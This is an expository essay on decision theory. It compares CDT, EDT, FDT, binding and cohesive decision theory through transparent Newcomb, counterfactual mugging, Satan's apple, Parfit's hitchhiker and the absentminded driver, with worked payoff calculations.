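| What she sees on the right | Take the right box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| A million | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
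| Nothing | $0 | $1,000 |

She gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes in either row. CDT and EDT both recommend doing so, as they did when the opaque box turned to glass. Schwarz also considers this the rational choice in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Functional decision theory (FDT), which selects the best output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is carried out, recommends leaving the $1,000 even when the million is visible.

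Unlike the bettor, the later self has not broken Conditionalization, since she believes exactly what the earlier self would have believed on seeing the same boxes. If the earlier self could ask her what was in the right box, the earlier self ought to trust the answer. But the earlier self doesn't want her to act on it, because the forecast depends on whether she is the kind of person who would.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, defends the later self in an online essay by answering an imagined critic. The critic is sure that the later self will take one box because she will recognise that as rational. DiGiovanni replies that rationality is supposed to be about winning, and that the two selves win in different ways. The earlier self wins if the predictor expects the later self to take one box, but the later self gains nothing by actually doing so. The critic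 then points out that the later self has the same values and would like them both to have the million. DiGiovanni agrees, but says that she already knows whether the million is there and that no decision of hers can make it more likely. If the box is empty, he says, the earlier self is to blame for not binding her to take one box.

The critic's final argument is that the later self is choosing a policy for transparent boxes, and that one-boxing is the best policy even from her perspective. DiGiovanni replies that one-boxing is best only for someone who is still uncertain what the box contains, so the critic has assumed what needed proving. This reply is fair, but his own argument has the same weakness. He sees no reason to measure winning from any perspective but the agent's own, and that is the later self's perspective only if she is the agent.

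Time-slice rationality does not by itself favour taking two boxes. In the original problem, where one box is opaque, a time-slice that follows EDT takes only that box because it has not seen inside. A reader of DiGiovanni's essay suggests there could be a time-slice version of FDT, which would take one box when the contents are hidden and both when they are visible. Dividing a person into moments therefore settles who is choosing and on what evidence, but not which decision theory the chooser should follow.

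### Intending to do something and binding oneself to it

Binding means fixing one's later choice in advance, so that one's later self cannot depart from it. DiGiovanni thinks the earlier self should bind the later self to take one box if she can, for the same reason that the young nobleman should tie the old man's hands if he can. But if the earlier self only intends that the later self take one box, the later self remains free to take both, and DiGiovanni denies that the intention puts her under any obligation. He compares the intention to one person endorsing a social norm, which does not rationally oblige anyone else to follow the norm.

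The critic objects that some time always passes between forming an intention and acting on it, so all rational action seems to involve following through. DiGiovanni distinguishes two kinds of ordinary case. Usually, the person learns nothing relevant in between and would make the same decision again. Sometimes, the earlier decision triggers the behaviour by itself, leaving the later self nothing to decide. Spohn's strict kind of decision, which excludes reconsidering, would belong to the second kind. With the transparent boxes, however, the later self has new information and still has a decision to make.

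People do get their future selves to go to the gym and to keep secrets. DiGiovanni thinks this works because the later self acquires new reasons to follow through. Once she has set out for the gym, it is less trouble to carry on than to turn back, and once she has promised to keep a secret, she would feel guilty about telling it. He struggles to imagine giving himself such strong feelings about the choice that, with two open boxes in front of him, he would feel worse about taking both than about taking one, especially if they held something he cared about for its own sake instead of money.

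A forum essay, *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as Commitment*, is more optimistic. It describes a "great commitment", a single resolution to do from now on whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory has a similar rule. The essay applies this to Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert when a driver finds him. The driver is an excellent predictor, and will take him to the city only if he expects the hitchhiker to pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once they arrive, nobody can make the hitchhiker pay. A hitchhiker who has made the great commitment pays anyway, out of loyalty to his past self, because he can't imagine doing anything else. The essay compares this to telling yourself at night to get up early, which can get you up even if you don't feel like it in the morning. It concedes that whether such loyalty would survive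 when one's life was at stake is an empirical question.

The two essays disagree less than they seem to. If the resolution holds, the earlier self has bound the later one, and DiGiovanni would approve of making it. He objects only to the further claim that the hitchhiker, once in the city, has a reason to pay. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked why someone who would gladly set up a bomb in advance to punish himself for not paying shouldn't skip the bomb and simply pay. DiGiovanni answers by putting another person in the hitchhiker's place. Suppose your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you and the driver in the city, and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. Nobody would ask why she doesn't just burn it.

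DiGiovanni also grants that it might be useful to persuade yourself in advance to follow updateless decision theory, on which an agent keeps to the policy that looked best before it learned anything. But he worries about how people will apply it. Some use it in problems where no earlier self existed who could have wanted to bind the later one. Others may mistake their intentions for commitments and give something up without getting the benefits of being bound, because they could still have decided otherwise.

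### The coin toss with one player and with three

The earlier coin-toss game, with $2 to win on heads and $1 to pay on tails, goes by the names counterfactual coin toss and counterfactual mugging. With a perfect predictor, paying is the better policy by $0.50 before the toss, but it can be the better policy even if the predictor sometimes errs. If the predictor is right with probability q, the two policies are worth, in dollars:

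Paying: 0.5 × q × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = q − 0.5

Refusing: 0.5 × (1 − q) × 2 = 1 − q

Paying is the better policy whenever q is above 0.75. Once the coin has landed tails, CDT and EDT still favour refusing, whatever q is, but FDT favours paying.

In *You're Not One "You"*, Alice, Bob and Clare each correspond to a time-slice of the single player:

| Three players | One player | What this player knows | Wants the dollar paid on tails? |
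|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, who accepts the game | You before the toss | The coin is fair | Yes |
| Bob, who may collect $2 | You after heads | Heads | Yes |
| Clare, who may pay $1 | You after tails | Tails | No |

In both versions, one party accepts the game and another has to pay, and the one who pays never collects the prize. The essay suggests that each time-slice tries to do its best for the people it may still become. Before the toss, these include a winner on heads and a payer on tails, but after tails only the payer is left. Clare's refusal disappoints Alice, but nobody would call the two of them together an irrational person, and according to the essay there is no more reason to call the single player irrational.

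In the version with Bob and Clare, both people exist however the coin lands, whereas in the version with time-slices, only one of the two corresponding slices ever exists.

A reader's comment on the essay raises a harder case, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. With the same stakes, the agent can pay $1 whichever way the coin lands, and she receives $2 if and only if the predictor forecast that she would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up $1 ahead either way, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. Both time-slices would be better off if both paid, so refusing can't be explained as one protecting itself at the other's expense. CDT still recommends refusing, because paying does not affect the forecast. A time-slice that follows EDT may pay, because paying on tails is good evidence that it would have paid on heads.

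### Different evidence or different concerns

Clare is clearly selfish, but it is less clear that selfishness is why the single player refuses to pay. The table below gives the value of paying relative to refusing when the predictor is perfect, under different assumptions about whom Clare cares about and what she takes into account.

| | She uses the fact that the coin landed tails | She weighs the toss as Alice did |
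|---|---|---|
| She cares only about herself | −$1 | −$0.50 |
| She cares equally about Bob | −$1 | +$0.50 |

She pays only in the bottom right corner. Selfishness is enough to make her refuse from either standpoint, but she can also refuse without it. A later self can therefore share all of the earlier self's values and still go against her wishes, as the bettor did.

This is even clearer when the boxes are transparent. Suppose both selves want the money to go to the same charity. The later self can still send it an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes, so wanting the charity to do well gives her no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. Schwarz makes a similar point about designing a successful agent. He would have it follow CDT and care what happens to others, which would make twins cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but he says it would still take both boxes.

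Whom the player cares about matters more if both results of the toss are real. Suppose a quantum coin lands heads in one branch of the world and tails in another, as on one of Fickle Frank's favourite interpretations of quantum mechanics. Clare is in the tails branch and knows it, and Bob is in the heads branch. If she follows EDT and cares about Bob as much as herself, she should pay, because paying $1 gives her near-certain news that Bob has his $2. She no longer has to pretend not to know how her coin landed. If she cares only about herself, she should refuse.

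Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, says that human beings seem to have indexical values, which refer to the person who has them. For example, I want not to be in pain myself, in addition to wanting less pain in the world. The utility function in Dai's theory excludes such values. He describes this as an implicit and not wholly intentional assumption, and thinks it may explain why many people find the theory's advice bizarre. He does not know how to drop the assumption and keep the theory's attractive features, and he is unsure whether indexical values are justified. Even giving up indexical values would not be enough to make Clare pay after an ordinary coin toss.

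## The whole plan as the thing chosen

Clare refuses to pay after tails because all she has left to choose is whether to hand over a dollar. On the opposite view, a single person plays the whole game and chooses one plan for it before the toss, so handing over the dollar is rational if the best plan includes it. Hedden denied that anyone can choose a series of acts spread over time. Arguments that people can do this come mostly from stories in which someone chooses sensibly every time and ends up with a disaster.

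### Satan's apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes a case of this kind. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within a fixed time. If she takes finitely many pieces, there is no penalty. If she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden. Suppose the pieces are a half, a quarter, an eighth of the apple and so on, that the value of each piece to her equals its fraction of the apple, and that losing Eden has a value of −10.

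Whichever piece Satan is offering, Eve does better to take it. If she is going to take finitely many of the others, this piece gives her more apple and she still stays in Eden. If she is going to take infinitely many, she will lose Eden anyway and may as well have the extra piece. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing every piece.

If Eve could settle the whole list of pieces at once, she should pick some large finite number. No number is best, because one more piece is always better, but any finite number gives her more than −9. When the offers come one by one, Arntzenius and colleagues think the right choice depends on what she can do about her later choices. If she can irrevocably commit herself to taking some finite number of pieces and no more, such as the first million, she should do so. If refusing the first piece would cause her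 to refuse all the others, she should refuse it. But if she cannot bind herself, and is sure that her present choice has no influence on the later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. Planning to stop after a million does not help, because when the next piece arrives she still gains by taking it.

To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles. Each adviser decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. Adviser 37 cannot affect the others, so he should advise her to take piece 37. If he thinks the others are like him, he has a reason to refuse under EDT, because his refusal is evidence that they will refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues, as causal decision theorists, reject that reason. Unlike Bob and Clare, the advisers all want the same thing, so the disaster does not come from a conflict of interest.

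Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that situations like this punish people "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They reject the idea that Eve's sequence of choices could be irrational when each choice is rational, because people face decisions one at a time and a rule about the whole sequence would not motivate them at any one of them. Paul Bartha, John Barker and Alan Hájek, in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, point out that Eve closely resembles someone with circular preferences. She too is vulnerable to a series of trades that drains her of money, although her preferences have no obvious defect.

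### Inability to bind as an excuse

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) calls the general form of this defence the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if the result arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

Binding here has to mean having extra options. At each point, an agent who can bind herself may pick any plan and go straight to where it would have led. Meacham explains that the willpower to always carry out one's plans would not be enough. If Eve plans to stop after a million pieces and does so, she violates standard decision theory by refusing the next piece, so she is no longer an example of someone following it. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes a bound later self as an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything.

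Meacham then applies the principle to the argument that one-boxers are right because they end up richer. Causal decision theorists can reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and they can point to cases where followers of EDT also end up poorer. One such case is the transparent boxes. Another, from Arntzenius, is a series of ten baseball games in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox each time. You must bet on every game, and before each bet an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win that bet.

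| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

CDT ignores the predictor's announcements because they give no information about what causes either team to win, so it recommends betting on the Yankees every time. The expected gain over ten bets is 10 × (0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2) = $7. Under EDT, the Red Sox bet looks better whatever the predictor tells you. If you hear that you will win, it wins $2 instead of $1, and if you hear that you will lose, it loses $1 instead of $2. So you always bet on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over ten bets.

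Given the Binding Principle, neither case counts against EDT. A follower of EDT who could bind herself would commit to the Yankees before hearing any predictions, and to one box before seeing what the boxes held. But binding does not always help CDT in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor makes the forecast before a follower of CDT is born, she cannot influence it by binding herself, so she takes both boxes and probably gets $1,000. Arntzenius and colleagues used the principle to defend standard theory, but in this dispute it favours EDT over CDT, which is awkward for them because all three are causal decision theorists.

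CDT does benefit from the principle elsewhere. In a case from Reed Richter, a man stands in the desert halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each. Death predicted which city he would go to and is waiting there. Jackals will eat him if he is still outside when night falls in five hours. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so by CDT he should turn round, and the same happens when he heads for Damascus. He wanders back and forth for four hours, tired and thirsty, until he has only just enough time to reach a city. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city at the start and walk there.

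Meacham still rejects the principle. He argues that adding options changes the problem, so the claim that Eve would have been fine if she could bind herself is a claim about a different situation. He accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result does not count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But this does not excuse standard decision theory, because other rules avoid the disaster without binding. Schwarz is more sympathetic to Arntzenius and colleagues, and is inclined to think that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind itself.

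### Cohesive decision theory and the hitchhiker

One rule that avoids the disaster is Meacham's cohesive decision theory. It evaluates comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem the agent might face. A decision problem consists of the agent's degrees of belief, her utilities and the acts available to her. Let CS be the proposition that she acts in accordance with a particular strategy, let ic be her initial degrees of belief, and let iu be her initial utilities. The cohesive expected utility of the strategy, summed over all possible worlds w, is:

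CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

The agent should perform the act picked out by a strategy that maximises this quantity. In the evidential version, ic(w : CS) is her initial probability for w given that she follows the strategy. In the causal version, it is the probability she gives w when she imagines following the strategy and changes only what doing so would causally affect.

The rule recommends whatever act she would have wanted to bind herself to. She need not have bound herself, made a plan, or even thought about the problem beforehand. What she has learned still matters, because a strategy can assign different acts to people with different beliefs.

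Parfit's hitchhiker, which goes back to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), illustrates the rule. Suppose the hitchhiker values his life at $1,000,000 and the driver predicts with 99% accuracy whether he will pay $1,000 in the city.

| Strategy | The driver takes him | The driver leaves him | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in the city | $999,000, with probability 99% | $0, with probability 1% | $989,010 |
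| Refuse in the city | $1,000,000, with probability 1% | $0, with probability 99% | $10,000 |

Paying is the better strategy if the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time. The evidential version of Meacham's theory recommends paying because following that strategy is evidence of a rescue. The causal version also recommends it if the driver judges the hitchhiker by signs of his strategy, such as his expression when he promises to pay, because the strategy then causes the rescue.

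In ordinary CDT and EDT, the man compares acts only when he reaches the city. By then he knows that he is safe, so both theories recommend refusing to pay, just as they recommend taking both transparent boxes. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, the follower of CDT dies in the desert because both he and the driver can foresee this refusal. He would gladly bind himself to pay. If he follows cohesive decision theory, he can get the ride without being bound. He still has a real decision to make in the city, and the theory recommends paying.

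The theory can also give bad advice. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar but expects that she would start drinking if she went. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory tells her to go, even though she will probably drink once she is there. It gives this advice because it evaluates each strategy on the assumption that she will carry it out. The same assumption lets the hitchhiker count on his later self to pay.

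### Gauthier's dispositions and McClennen's plans

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen had already defended acts like the hitchhiker's payment by assessing something larger than the act. In his early work, Gauthier argued that an act could be rational because it expressed a disposition that was good for the agent to have, even if a different act would have been better for her.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) aims for his life to go as well as possible, and applies a stricter test to commitments. As MacIntosh (2022) explains in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing*, it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never formed the intention. The comparison is with making no commitment at all, as the passage quoted by Mintoff (2022) in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* also makes clear, and not with breaking the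 commitment after you have benefited from it.

The hitchhiker's commitment passes this test, because if he pays he is alive and $1,000 poorer, whereas without the commitment he would probably have died in the desert. The coin-toss player's commitment fails after tails, because paying leaves her $1 worse off than if she had never made it. By this test she should refuse, although the disposition to pay was worth $0.50 before the toss. A good predictor would foresee her refusal and withhold the $2 on heads. Gauthier's later test therefore supports keeping a commitment that has turned out well, but not one that was a good gamble and has turned out badly.

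In McClennen's theory, the agent chooses a whole plan. His resolute chooser carries out her plan because she adopted it, even if she would choose differently were she starting afresh. Meacham notes that rules like McClennen's and Gauthier's require Eve to stop taking pieces if she has planned to, whereas cohesive decision theory only permits her to stop. But resolute choice depends on having made a plan, and someone who first hears about the coin-toss game after the coin has landed tails has none to carry out. Cohesive decision theory would still have her pay.

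Parfit disagreed with Gauthier about what a good disposition can justify. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) notes that Gauthier concedes that an act may be worse for us, and that we may know this when we do it. Parfit held that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. On this view, the hitchhiker might have excellent reasons to become someone who pays, even though paying would still be irrational.

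### The next act or the whole policy as evidence

A follower of EDT who makes a series of choices has to decide how much of her own future behaviour to treat as evidence. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) shows that she can treat either her next act alone or her whole policy as evidence. The agent in the paper alternates between acting and observing for a fixed number of steps. A hidden state, such as a forecast or a disease, may influence both its actions and its observations.

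Let h be everything the agent has done and observed so far, a its next act, e its next observation, and π its policy for the later acts. Let V(next) be the value of continuing with the policy after observing e, which the agent calculates in the same way. The three formulas for the value of a are:

EDT, next act only: V(a) = Σ Pr(e | h, a) × (u(e) + V(next))

EDT, whole policy: V(a) = Σ Pr(e | h, a, π) × (u(e) + V(next))

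CDT: V(a) = Σ Pr(e | h, do(a)) × (u(e) + V(next))

The expression do(a) means supposing that the act happens while ignoring whatever would normally have caused it, so the act is no evidence about the hidden state. CDT could also have a policy version, but Everitt and colleagues prove that it gives the same probabilities, because later acts cannot cause an earlier observation and CDT does not treat them as evidence about it. So CDT has one natural extension to sequences, while EDT has two.

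The two versions of EDT can assign very different values to the same policy. Suppose the agent may look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing, and the two forecasts are initially equally likely. One policy is to look and then take one box whatever is inside. If only the next act counts as evidence, this policy is worth $500,000, because looking is no evidence about the forecast, and once the agent has seen what is in the box, taking one box adds no further evidence. If the whole policy counts as evidence, it is worth $990,000, because an agent who will one-box has a 99% chance of finding the million.

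Neither version recommends this policy, however, because Everitt and colleagues require every later act to seem best at the time, and after looking, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Under both versions of EDT, the agent should therefore not look and should take one box. This differs greatly from Meacham's evidential theory, under which an agent who had looked should still take one box. The policy version of EDT uses the whole policy as evidence, but the agent still chooses each act separately.

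Everitt and colleagues also give an example where the two versions recommend different acts. Half of all agents have a parasite that makes them ill, a loss of 10. A doctor can remove it for a fee of 4, which healthy patients also pay. Among agents who skip the doctor, the healthy ones always meet a kitten and the infected ones do so 20% of the time. Infected agents pet the kitten 80% of the time, and healthy ones 20%. Petting is worth only 1, so both versions of EDT recommend leaving the kitten alone.

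If only the next act counts as evidence, an agent that skips the doctor has a 40% chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten and a 60% chance of meeting one. If it meets a kitten and refuses to pet it, its chance of illness is 1 in 21. Illness has a value of −10, so skipping the doctor is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3, and the agent pays the doctor's fee of 4 instead. If the whole policy counts as evidence, the chance of meeting a kitten rises to 21 in 31, skipping the doctor is worth about −3.5, and the agent skips the doctor. Everitt and colleagues interpret this as the agent taking its willingness to refuse a kitten as evidence that it is healthy.

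The paper's calculation depends on an odd detail. Agents that meet no kitten still make an empty second choice, and in the model they choose "no" half the time. Agents that do meet one choose "no" 70% of the time, which is why a policy of saying "no" makes a kitten more likely. Without the empty choice, skipping would be worth about −5.1 under the policy version, and the agent would go to the doctor under both versions. The formulas would still differ, but the example supports the paper's interpretation less than it first appears to.

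### Ahmed's sequential argument

The philosopher Arif Ahmed uses a pair of choices to attack the usual case for two-boxing. That case relies on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know that some particular alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this principle for single acts should also accept it for sequences of acts, and that CDT violates it for sequences.

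His example, Newcomb Insurance, begins with an empty transparent box and an opaque box that holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. You take either the opaque box or both boxes. Before you learn what was in the opaque box, you must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
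|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

You are almost certain that the predictor is right, so CDT recommends betting "right" when the time comes to bet. But whichever forecast the predictor made, taking one box and betting "right" pays $50 less than taking both and betting "wrong", and taking both and betting "right" pays $50 less than taking one and betting "wrong". So CDT leads to a pair of choices that you know is worse than another pair. EDT avoids this problem by its own standard, because it recommends taking one box and betting "right", for a near-certain $125, whether you choose the acts together or separately.

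Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that the principle makes sense only for things you control. When you choose a box, you do not control your later bet, so you should treat it like another person's act. Two prisoners who both take their thousands also know of a pair of acts that would have been better, but neither could have brought it about alone. He thinks you should take one box and bet "right", even though you know the opposite pair would pay $175.

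Schwarz admits it is still strange that CDT's advice depends on whether you make the two choices together or one after the other, since you learn nothing relevant between them and your desires do not change. He explains this by saying that you control both acts only if you make them together. This answer is consistent, but someone who thinks a person chooses whole plans will deny that the later bet is like another person's act.

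Choosing whole plans would not give a causal decision theorist an easy answer either. If you expect to take one box, the best plan seems to be taking both and betting that the predictor is wrong. If you expect to take both, it seems to be taking one and making the same bet. Schwarz finds that no plan remains best once you have settled on it, and that the only stable state is indecision.

### Where the plan starts

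Anyone who evaluates a whole plan has to choose the point in time from which to evaluate it. Meacham's formula uses initial beliefs and utilities, and he considers several meanings of "initial". The first beliefs the agent ever had seem an arbitrary choice, since one might as well take the last. He prefers the beliefs she ought to have with no evidence. Another possibility is the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation.

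The choice of starting beliefs matters even for the evidential version. Suppose the agent comes into existence already knowing what is in both boxes. If the theory starts from her actual first beliefs, it recommends taking both boxes, but if it starts from what she should have believed without evidence, it can recommend taking one box, because those beliefs leave the contents open.

Utilities raise a similar question. A theory that uses initial utilities would hold Hedden's Russian nobleman at 60 to the values he started out with. Meacham also offers a second version that uses the agent's current utilities, together with her present estimate of what her initial beliefs were:

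CoEU2(CS) = Σ cr(ic) × Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)

Here cr(ic) is her current probability that her initial beliefs were ic, and u is her current utility. The outer sum runs over the initial beliefs she might have had, and the inner sum over possible worlds. Because the formula uses current utility, the old man is no longer bound by his youthful values, but the best plan can change when his values do.

Some critics ask why an agent should do what seemed reasonable given her initial beliefs when she now knows better. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" simply means what standard decision theory recommends. In his view, a decision rule is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. But people's intuitions about Newcomb-like problems differ, so his reply is unlikely to persuade someone who finds it obvious that the hitchhiker should keep his money.

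If the prediction comes too early, a causal planner will plan to take both boxes whatever her initial beliefs. Suppose the predictor read her DNA at birth, forecast her choice from it and filled the opaque box accordingly. Her probability that the million is there may be different when she is five and when she is fifty, but at any given age it is the same for both plans, because neither can change her DNA at birth or the forecast based on it. So planning to take both boxes is always better by $1,000, just as taking both was in the original problem. Evidence-free beliefs do not help, since forgetting when the predictor read her DNA would not give her any influence over the forecast. An evidential planner who has not seen inside the opaque box still plans to take only that box, because following that plan is evidence that she was born with the DNA of a one-boxer.

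CDT would favour one box only if someone chose before the predictor read the DNA. A parent who could select the child's DNA would do better to select a one-boxer's, since the expected payoff is $990,000 rather than $11,000, but then the parent would be choosing.

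## Choices that one person cannot tell apart: the absentminded driver

A planner can usually give different instructions for different moments. The hitchhiker can tell the desert from the city, and Eve can count the pieces of apple. But a forgetful person may face the same choice twice without knowing whether it is the first time or the second. The same rule must then cover both occasions, and it is unclear whether the person is making one choice or two.

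### Two exits that look the same

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second exit from the highway leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he misses both he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he is so absentminded that when he reaches one he cannot tell whether he has already passed the other.

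A plan to continue at the first exit and leave at the second is no use to him, because he won't know which instruction applies. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, but he can do better by leaving the matter to chance. Suppose he continues with probability p at every exit he reaches. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth:

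4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, which gives an expected value of 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives 1.25.

His choices at the two exits are correlated, like the twins' choices, because he reasons the same way at both. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *absentminded driver* points out that this correlation comes from his poor memory alone, without a predictor.

The puzzle begins when he reaches an exit. Suppose he has no coin and has planned to continue. He will pass both exits, so he considers it equally likely that he is at either one. Exiting now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, against 1 for continuing. So he wants to abandon his plan, although his values haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit. But if he is a driver who exits, he never gets past the first exit, so he must be at the first one and should continue. Piccione and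 Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles. One is to keep to the best plan unless your information or preferences change, and the other is to always maximise expected value given your current beliefs.

### Where the driver thinks he is

The driver can know the whole map and still not know where on it he is. A belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like, is a self-locating belief. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities to such beliefs, and they usually discuss the question through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is or how the coin landed. Schwarz lays out the two main answers:

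| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A halfer argues that Beauty has learned nothing about the coin, so she should still give heads a probability of 1/2. A thirder argues that she should give it 1/3, because if the experiment ran many times, about a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

Suppose the driver continues with probability 2/3. Over 300 trips he would reach the first exit 300 times and the second about 200 times, so a thirder gives 3/5 to being at the first exit. A halfer weights every trip equally, however many exits it includes. One third of trips include only the first exit. The other two thirds include both, and the halfer splits that 2/3 evenly between the exits, which gives 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 to being at the first. In general, if the driver continues with probability p, the probability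 of being at the first exit is 1/(1 + p) for a thirder and 1 − p/2 for a halfer. Piccione and Rubinstein mostly use thirding, but they find both rules reasonable.

### Changing the choice at one exit

In 1956 the economist Robert Strotz proposed treating a person as a collection of selves, each of whom takes the others' choices as given. In this multiselves approach, each self controls one information set, a set of situations that the person cannot tell apart. The driver's two exits form one information set, so he would have only one self. Piccione and Rubinstein's modified multiselves approach gives him a separate self for each time he chooses.

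Suppose he is a thirder who planned to continue with probability 2/3. The self at the present exit expects its twin to follow the plan at any other exit, and considers changing only what happens here:

Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The two acts are tied, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. With any other probability he would have a reason, because exiting would be better if he expected to continue more than two times in three, and continuing would be better if he expected to continue less often. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in every problem of this kind, a person who can randomise has no reason to depart from the best plan.

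Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, consider this the correct analysis. They argue that the driver controls only what he does at the exit where he is, and that he knows the same reasoning applies at both exits. They deny that there is a paradox, although the driver's considerations in the bar differ from those on the road. Rabinowicz (2003), in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument.

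The tie is a weak reason for following the plan, though. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, objects that a driver who is certain he will continue with probability 2/3 should be indifferent between all his options, so it is hard to see why he would pick a coin that tells him to continue two times in three, or how he could be certain that he will. If he has no coin, his plan fails the test, because he planned to continue but exiting here is still worth 2. Aumann and colleagues found the version without a coin less interesting, but Piccione and Rubinstein think the puzzle is strongest there, because a driver may well have no way to randomise.

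Schwarz's draft also claims that no probability passes the test if the first exit pays 1 instead of 0. This seems to be a mistake. The best plan in that case is to toss a fair coin, and once the driver is on the road, exiting and continuing are both worth 2, so the plan passes.

### Changing the choice at both exits

The driver might instead expect to do at the next exit whatever he decides to do at this one. Let a be his probability of being at the first exit. If he chooses to continue with probability p now and at any later exit, he can expect:

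a × (4p − 3p²) + (1 − a) × (4 − 3p)

The first bracket is the value of the rest of the trip from the first exit, and the second is its value from the second exit. If a is at least 3/7, the best p is (7a − 3)/(6a). The driver who planned on p = 2/3 has a = 3/5, so his best p is now 1/3, which is worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to the plan.

He can't settle on 1/3, because a driver who continues with that probability should give 3/4, not 3/5, to being at the first exit. For a stable answer, his beliefs have to fit the probability he chooses. Substituting a = 1/(1 + p) gives p = (4 − 3p)/6, so p = 4/9 and he exits with probability 5/9, as Piccione and Rubinstein found. (Their later reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), at one point gives 5/9 as the probability of continuing, which must be a slip.) Judged from the bar, this plan is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19.

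It is not obvious which decision theory would lead him there. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, notes that varying both choices together is an evidential way of reasoning. But under EDT, the driver's choice is also evidence about what he did at an exit he may already have passed, and so about where he is. His value for a should then change with each p he considers, and the expected value becomes:

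(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p)

Under EDT, changing p, the driver's probability of continuing at an exit, changes the choice at both exits and also changes a, the probability that he is at the first one. His expected payoff is then highest when p is about 0.53. CDT holds fixed both a and the choice at the other exit, and its stable answer is 2/3. The calculation that leads to 4/9 varies the two choices together, as EDT does, but keeps a fixed, as CDT does.

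A 4/9 probability of continuing makes sense under CDT for one kind of driver, who could bind himself at any exit to use the same coin at the next. His choice would affect what he does later but not what he did earlier. Piccione and Rubinstein's reply describes a case much like this. A computer program works out the rational probability at each exit and lets the driver accept it or replace the program with one that uses some other fixed probability from then on. Continuing with probability 4/9 is the only output he never has a reason to replace.

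### The four combinations

Schwarz (2015) concludes that the solution depends on both the rule for self-locating belief and the decision theory, and that all four combinations give different results. The table follows his formulas for the problem. Each cell shows the stable probability of continuing and what the driver thinks the trip is worth once he is at an exit.

| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
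| Thirding | 0.53, worth about 1.67 | 2/3, worth 1.6 and tied with every alternative |
| Halfing | 2/3, worth 4/3 | No stable probability |

Halfing with EDT gives the same formula as the calculation from the bar, 4p − 3p², so the driver keeps his plan and still values it the same. Thirding with EDT gives a lower probability of continuing, 0.53, because it counts a trip once for every exit the driver reaches. Trips that get past the first exit count twice, which makes disasters at the first exit seem rarer than they are. Calculated from the bar, continuing with probability 0.53 is worth only about 1.28.

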